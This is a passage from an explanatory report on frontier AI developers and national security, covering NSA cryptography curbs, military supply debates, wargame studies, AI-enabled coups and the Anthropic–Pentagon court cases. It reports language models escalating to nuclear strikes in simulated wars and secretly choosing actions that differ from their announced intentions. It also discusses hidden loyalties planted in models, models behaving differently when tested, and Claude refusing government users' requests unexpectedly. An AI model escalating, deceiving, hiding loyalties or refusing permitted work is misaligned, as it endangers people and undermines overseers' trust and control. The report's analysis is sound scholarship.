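But an institute with a narrow job does not stop regulators, courts or universities from studying other harms. The British institute also studies whether models can escape human control. The critique is stronger where money and attention are scarce. If a government has one small team that understands frontier models and assigns it to weapons risks, it may have nobody left who can examine how a model treats welfare claimants.

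*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) also argues that developers' looser idea of safety is displacing the stricter one that engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants. Those engineers first decide how often a system may fail, then require evidence that it fails less often than that. In civil aviation, a fault that would destroy an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, which reveals particular failures but does not establish how often the system will fail. By the arithmetic used above for the nuclear classifier, showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without a failure.

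According to Khlaaf and West, fear of losing an arms race gives officials an excuse to accept the looser standard for military systems, where errors can kill. An agency can work with developers without accepting that standard. The Pentagon can demand its own evidence of reliability, and safety engineers inside government could teach developers stricter habits. Whether it does so is a matter of how armed forces buy and test AI. Passing CAISI's tests for weapons risks would not certify a model as reliable in combat.

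### The cryptography request

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, protects bank transfers, software updates and military communications. Anthropic published some of its early AI discoveries in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

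On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national-security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

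*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Reuters' sources said Google had also paused and Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence for the request therefore comes from anonymous sources, though several news organisations have reported the request separately.

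On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not present in the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early.

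The statement named no algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts were left to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, which help secure web connections. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. The replacements carry some risk too. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new.

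Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the discoveries. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. More subtle results, such as the AES attack, may need review by human experts even when a computer has checked a proof. If only a few people with security clearances see such a result, an error in it could cause an expensive and unnecessary migration across the whole internet.

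### Secrecy and open science

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser separates two decisions that the reported request combines, whether to publish a discovery and whether to look for one (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to repair systems before attackers learn of the weaknesses. She opposes slowing the research, because mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few companies. She wrote this the day before the joint statement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI cited her with approval. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and disclosed the connection.

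Delaying publication is ordinary practice in computer security, but stopping research is harder to justify because it helps only while rivals remain behind. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter's estimate that Chinese open-weight models will make the same discoveries in six to nine months. Mowshowitz's own guess is closer to twelve. On either estimate, rivals could catch up while much of the internet still uses the old cryptographic methods, and American defenders would know less about which of those methods were unsafe.

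The best reason for a pause is that an attack cannot be stolen before someone has worked it out, and a finished attack would be much easier to steal and use than a model that might rediscover it. But Mowshowitz notes that companies continue to train stronger general models, and that a spy who stole one could use it to resume the research. He therefore estimates that a pause in cryptography alone would gain at most a year or two. He still thinks the government is best placed to decide. So does OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects it to set the "rules of engagement" for this work.

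Reuters reported that the NSA had drafted rules and shared them with the companies. The rules might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limit how far paying customers could use AI to look for flaws in algorithms, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the drafts would become formal rules or who would enforce them. Companies and independent experts have objected that such controls would hurt national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). Clearances would also exclude most foreign researchers and many academics, who are the people most likely to notice a mistake.

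### An agency that attacks and defends

The proposed first look is contentious because the NSA's two jobs conflict. The agency has a reason to repair a weakness quickly to protect American secrets, but keeping it quiet could help the agency read foreign ones. Many foreign targets use the same encryption as American banks and hospitals, so the agency usually can't repair American systems without also making its targets more secure.

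The NSA's work on past standards gives reasons both to trust and to suspect it. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, which became the most widely used cipher of its time. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped to strengthen the design against all attacks except trying every possible key, while pressing for a shorter key that would make that attack easier. Until around 1990, academics had not published one of the main attack techniques that the design resisted, so for more than a decade outsiders could not tell how much the NSA's secret knowledge had made the cipher safer.

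A worse case was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make cryptographic keys, which NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) recount how documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had subverted it.

The generator kept a secret number, *s*, and used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it calculated the point *sQ* and output most of the digits of its first coordinate. It then took the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. The two calculations looked unrelated, but someone who knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* could reconstruct *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and predict everything the generator would produce next. Whoever chose the two points could have chosen *d* first.

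NIST later withdrew the standard. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), by an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, uses this history to argue against the proposed rules. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware whose keys the government would have held. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually abandoned the plan. Blaze was an independent researcher testing a design that the NSA had helped to produce, and clearance rules could discourage that kind of work.

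American agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy. Such secrecy can do harm, as with the flaw behind WannaCry, which the NSA reportedly used for more than five years before telling Microsoft.

In December 2026 the NSA urged people to replace vulnerable encryption, so its defensive side seems to have prevailed at least in part. It may have acted because it feared that China would soon find the same weaknesses. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of them, which only people with access to classified information could confirm. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. NIST would start with more trust, but it might struggle to do this alone. VandeHei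 describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skill to handle an encryption crisis, and NIST's December statement did not identify any affected algorithms.

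## Should frontier developers supply armed forces and intelligence services?

Supplying AI to an army or a spy agency raises moral questions that safety testing does not, because the customer may use it to kill or monitor people. The case for supply is strongest for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and defending networks, and weakest for monitoring a country's own citizens and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, generally supports military supply but opposes roughly those last two uses, which led to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

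### The case for supply

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence services, expects AI to replace nuclear weapons as the basis for deterring attacks. "The atomic age is ending," Karp and Zamiska write in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of their book that Palantir posted in April 2026. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion from a forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he imagines a data centre containing 100 million AI "geniuses". A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

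The forecast may be wrong, and Amodei's company would profit if governments believed it. But the argument from deterrence doesn't depend on 100 million geniuses. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. An army that does these things faster is harder to surprise. One weakness of the argument is that deterrence works only if the adversary knows what it faces, and demonstrating software, unlike parading a missile, may teach the adversary how to counter it.

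Karp and Zamiska also argue from duty. They believe that Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt" to the United States because public money paid for much of the research behind American technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). They argue that if a marine asks for better software, engineers should build it, as they should a better rifle, and keep their doubts about the war for political debate. This is persuasive for equipment that protects soldiers, who did not choose the war. But public investment alone is not a sufficient reason to supply armed forces, because Chinese developers have benefited from it too, and the same debt would oblige them to supply the PLA. Supporters of the American case also need to show that voters can remove the people who give the orders.

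Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in February 2026 that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and the armed forces comply, so a company that adds its own limits is making policy without a mandate. "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Amodei partly agrees, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

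In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then tell it which missions to fly. He also asks readers who distrust President Trump to imagine a different president in 2029, whose AI supplier refuses to support civil-rights enforcement. But he thinks companies are free to decline the Pentagon's business, just as the Pentagon is free to take it elsewhere. The democratic argument therefore counts against a supplier that tries to direct military operations, but not against one that refuses to sell. It is also weaker where elected representatives have not decided the question. Rozenshtein notes that Congress has required some reporting on military AI but has set no substantive rules about which uses are acceptable.

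In March 2026, Karp suggested that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military would invite nationalisation (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). The risk of nationalisation would be a reason for executives to be cautious, but it doesn't make supplying the military right.

Refusal may also achieve little, because another supplier can take on the work, sometimes on looser terms. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 and Palantir took it on. When Anthropic would not accept all lawful uses in 2026, OpenAI and xAI did, and Google followed, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and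 that Google's did not.

This does not mean a careful company should always stay, because its care helps only while it can insist on its conditions. If it would accept any terms to keep the contract, the Pentagon gets what it would have got from a careless company.

### Reliability and simulated wars

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He says frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to control them today, though he thinks such weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that models like Gemini are also too slow and too large to run on a drone. For now, officers are more likely to ask a model for advice, and researchers have used wargames to study what advice they might get.

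*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, the model wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no conflict.

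The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even in games that began peacefully. The imaginary countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results.

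Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to that player.

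Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked an extreme but lesser step. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred opponents, who backed down only about a quarter of the time.

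The rules of the game may explain some of this. Whichever player acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A player who made concessions would usually have lost territory. No people played, so the experiment cannot show that human leaders would have been more careful under the same rules. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive.

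Payne's most useful result for a military buyer is how differently GPT-5.2 behaved in games with and without a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline, and 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 restrained, so armed forces can't assume that a model's behaviour in one exercise will carry over to another, let alone to a real crisis.

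*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) responds to such findings by repeating an earlier wargame with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make. Escalation fell substantially, and the paper concludes that calls to restrict the use of these models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging for careful users, but it also confirms that escalation depends heavily on how someone sets up the model.

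People are unreliable too, and sometimes they are too slow. Michael gives the example of a drone swarm approaching a military base faster than a person can react. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades for the same reason. Engineers can test a gun thousands of times because its job is narrow, but nobody can test a chatbot in every crisis in which a general might consult it. Unreliability is therefore a reason to rule out some uses of frontier models, at least for now, but not to refuse to supply armed forces altogether.

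### Cheap surveillance

An intelligence service that wants to watch a whole population needs data and people to read it. In the United States, brokers sell much of that data, which comes from apps and websites that record where people go and what they look at. Police usually need a warrant to demand someone's location history from a phone company, but an agency can buy similar information without one. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data and had searched the American records five times in two and a half years.

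Until recently the cost of labour limited what an agency could do with these records. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents. If an American analyst needed one day to turn a person's purchased records into an account of their movements, friends and opinions, covering all 340 million Americans would keep about 1.5 million analysts busy for a year. As Amodei puts it, AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. If a model could do the analysts' work for a dollar a person, it would cost $340 million, a tiny part of what the United States spends on intelligence. The dollar is only an illustration, but the government could afford even $10 a person.

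According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Michael pointed to the "robust set of laws" on surveillance. But legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy commercial data and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Parnell's assurance covers this practice only if the Pentagon counts it as surveillance. Trump's June memorandum has the same gap, because it bars security agencies only from unlawful surveillance.

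A better reply is that the law is at fault and Congress should fix it. Rozenshtein points out that AI analysis of public information might be what agencies need to find genuine threats, and that reasonable people disagree about how much is acceptable. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, whereas an agency refused by one company can use a competitor. Amodei also wants Congress to stop the government from buying information it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Until Congress acts, a supplier's contract is one of the few limits available.

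Anthropic's condition on mass surveillance applies only within the United States, so it would not protect a person in another country whose phone records end up in an American database. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would let democracies use tools against autocracies even where he considers it illegitimate to use those tools at home.

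### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a danger that depends on more capable AI than armies have today. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed many soldiers to carry out orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow sent troops into the city, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

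AI could remove this obstacle gradually. A government might give AI systems some of the work of soldiers and officials for ordinary reasons, such as speed and cost. If engineers build the systems to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, each job they take over leaves one fewer person who could refuse an order. Eventually a president or general might be able to defy a court or cancel an election with only a handful of human helpers. AI would only have to replace enough people that those who remained could not stop the plot.

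Davidson and colleagues also consider plots that begin inside a company. An executive or rogue engineer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them before the government buys it, and the model might pass on that loyalty to later models it helps build. Or a small group could keep the most capable model for itself and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design that nobody else could match. Denying the government military AI would not prevent either plot, and might make them easier.

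Amodei shares the concern about governments. According to The Decoder, he worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also thinks companies could become powerful enough to capture the state.

No one has carried out a coup this way, and current AI cannot replace an army. The argument rests on a forecast, as does Amodei's picture of marines and swordsmen. Anyone who accepts that AI could soon determine the outcome of wars should also take seriously the possibility that someone could use it to seize power.

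Supporters of supply can answer that the remedy is to build the systems differently. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and dividing control of military systems among several people. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. He also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

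These safeguards conflict with what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only model officials had authorised for classified settings until early 2026, and that Michael was alarmed that "some refusal" by the software might leave troops at risk in the middle of a fight. A model trained to refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones by mistake. Buying from several suppliers would protect the Pentagon against the failure of one model, but not if all the models had the same safeguard.

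Trump's June memorandum settles part of this conflict in the Pentagon's favour by barring suppliers from disabling military AI. The rule prevents an unelected company executive from incapacitating the armed forces, but it also removes a possible check on a president who misuses them.

### Project Maven and the letters of 2026

Engineers can object to military work on grounds of conscience, whatever their employer decides. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted a ban on weapons work, which it has since dropped. The protest had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued the programme with Palantir and other companies.

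In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also worried that Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks.

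The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, but Google signed the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons why workers had lost influence. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms by then, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown how a company could suffer for refusing.

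General-purpose models have also made it harder for individual employees to opt out of military work. An engineer who objected to Maven in 2018 could work on something else at Google, but in 2026 anyone who improved Gemini for the public might also be improving it for the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

Karp and Zamiska are impatient with what they call "theatrical debates" about military technology. Employees can resign, and a thousand of them have no more right than a chief executive to set defence policy. But an employee who refuses to do military work is not stopping others from doing it. A company could respect that choice by telling staff about military contracts before it signs them. According to the DeepMind researcher, Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating one, and many employees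 did not know about it.

Protest had more effect at OpenAI. After the company made its own agreement with the Pentagon, employees objected, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The threat of losing customers may have given OpenAI's staff an advantage that Google's lacked. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, called its terms "shameful". The researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped to use what "little leverage" remained to make Google's leaders more open about their military work.

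## Can a developer limit how the military uses its models?

A developer can write limits into a contract, but it may be unable to enforce them once its model is running on a military network. It can also lose its defence business by insisting on them, as Anthropic did in 2026 after refusing to allow two uses of Claude. A judge in San Francisco ruled most of the government's response illegal, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the part that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

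### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

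In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

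Under such a clause, the Pentagon must still follow the law, but the supplier gives up any limit of its own that is stricter than the law. The Pentagon's lawyers make the initial decision about what the law allows. If Congress or the Pentagon later relaxes a rule, the permitted uses can grow without a new negotiation.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft wording by email from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. They also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

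Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

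That act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It is much less clear that a president could use it to make a company sell on terms it had rejected, or retrain a model so that it refused less. Hegseth never carried out this threat. As Lin pointed out, it also contradicted the other threat, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

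### The ban and the two designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

About an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

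The formal designations came on 3 March, under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that foreign enemies would sabotage military computers through the military's suppliers. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered.

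The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any federal agency can use it, and its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The agency must make similar written findings, and normally has to give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond first. In urgent cases it can exclude the supplier immediately and hear its objections later. The Pentagon took this urgent route, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

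Challenges under the 2018 act go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in that court and one in San Francisco against the actions not taken under the act.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily in March and ruled against them on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

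Lin was not convinced. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Officials first mentioned a designation after the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the § 3252 designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the email made little sense if he really believed that the company might sabotage the armed forces.

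She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, because the company had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with the company.

Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

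Testing is a weaker safeguard than the judge's answer implies, because a model can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told her AI models are too large and "opaque" to inspect like hardware. But that is true of every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead of Anthropic's.

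Finally, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That court had required the Pentagon to let Hesai see and answer the unclassified evidence before listing it, unless there was a specific reason for urgency.

Anthropic won only part of what it sought. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude as long as it did so lawfully.

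### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

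Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

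Lin had considered similar incidents and thought them minor. The refusals she examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The alleged objection to a military operation was a question an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked another supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

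Katsas had a better argument, which was that the model itself could be unpredictable. A developer can train a model to refuse before delivering it, without needing remote access afterwards. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he had suggested at the May hearing that even setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model.

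It is unclear whether an unexpected refusal amounts to sabotage or manipulation, since a supplier that discloses its safeguards isn't deceiving anyone. The majority's conclusion is easier to reach under the 2018 act than under § 3252, because the act doesn't require the supplier to be an adversary.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. The judges also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. They left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

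Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic was not a "supply chain risk" as the act defines it. (Clearinghouse's summary omits the "not", apparently by mistake.) At the May hearing, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The two courts differed most over how far to trust the government's stated reasons. Before either ruling, Tuli (2026) had argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that judges should separate real security judgements from pretexts. Lin did this by comparing what officials said with what they did. The majority accepted that the contract dispute was a real reason and gave the Pentagon wide latitude in how to respond.

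### How both rulings can stand

The government had told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Each court ruled on a different designation. Lin's court also belongs to a different circuit, so the D.C. Circuit cannot overturn her decision.

| Government action | Legal basis | Outcome |
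|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Presidential directive | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |
| Pentagon designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Pentagon designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1 |

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for unrelated business.

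The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. Lin concluded that he wanted to punish a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he wanted a contract term. He may have wanted both, but Lin held that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the measures she reviewed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the San Francisco case, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until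 the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that the government was expected to fight her August decision too. The two sides have not announced a settlement.

The surviving designation could have some of the same effect as the contractor order that Lin struck down. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A small supplier may find that easier than proving which of its projects have used Claude.

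### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's ban. It said it had the same two prohibitions as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, but it protected them differently. The passages it published allow the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

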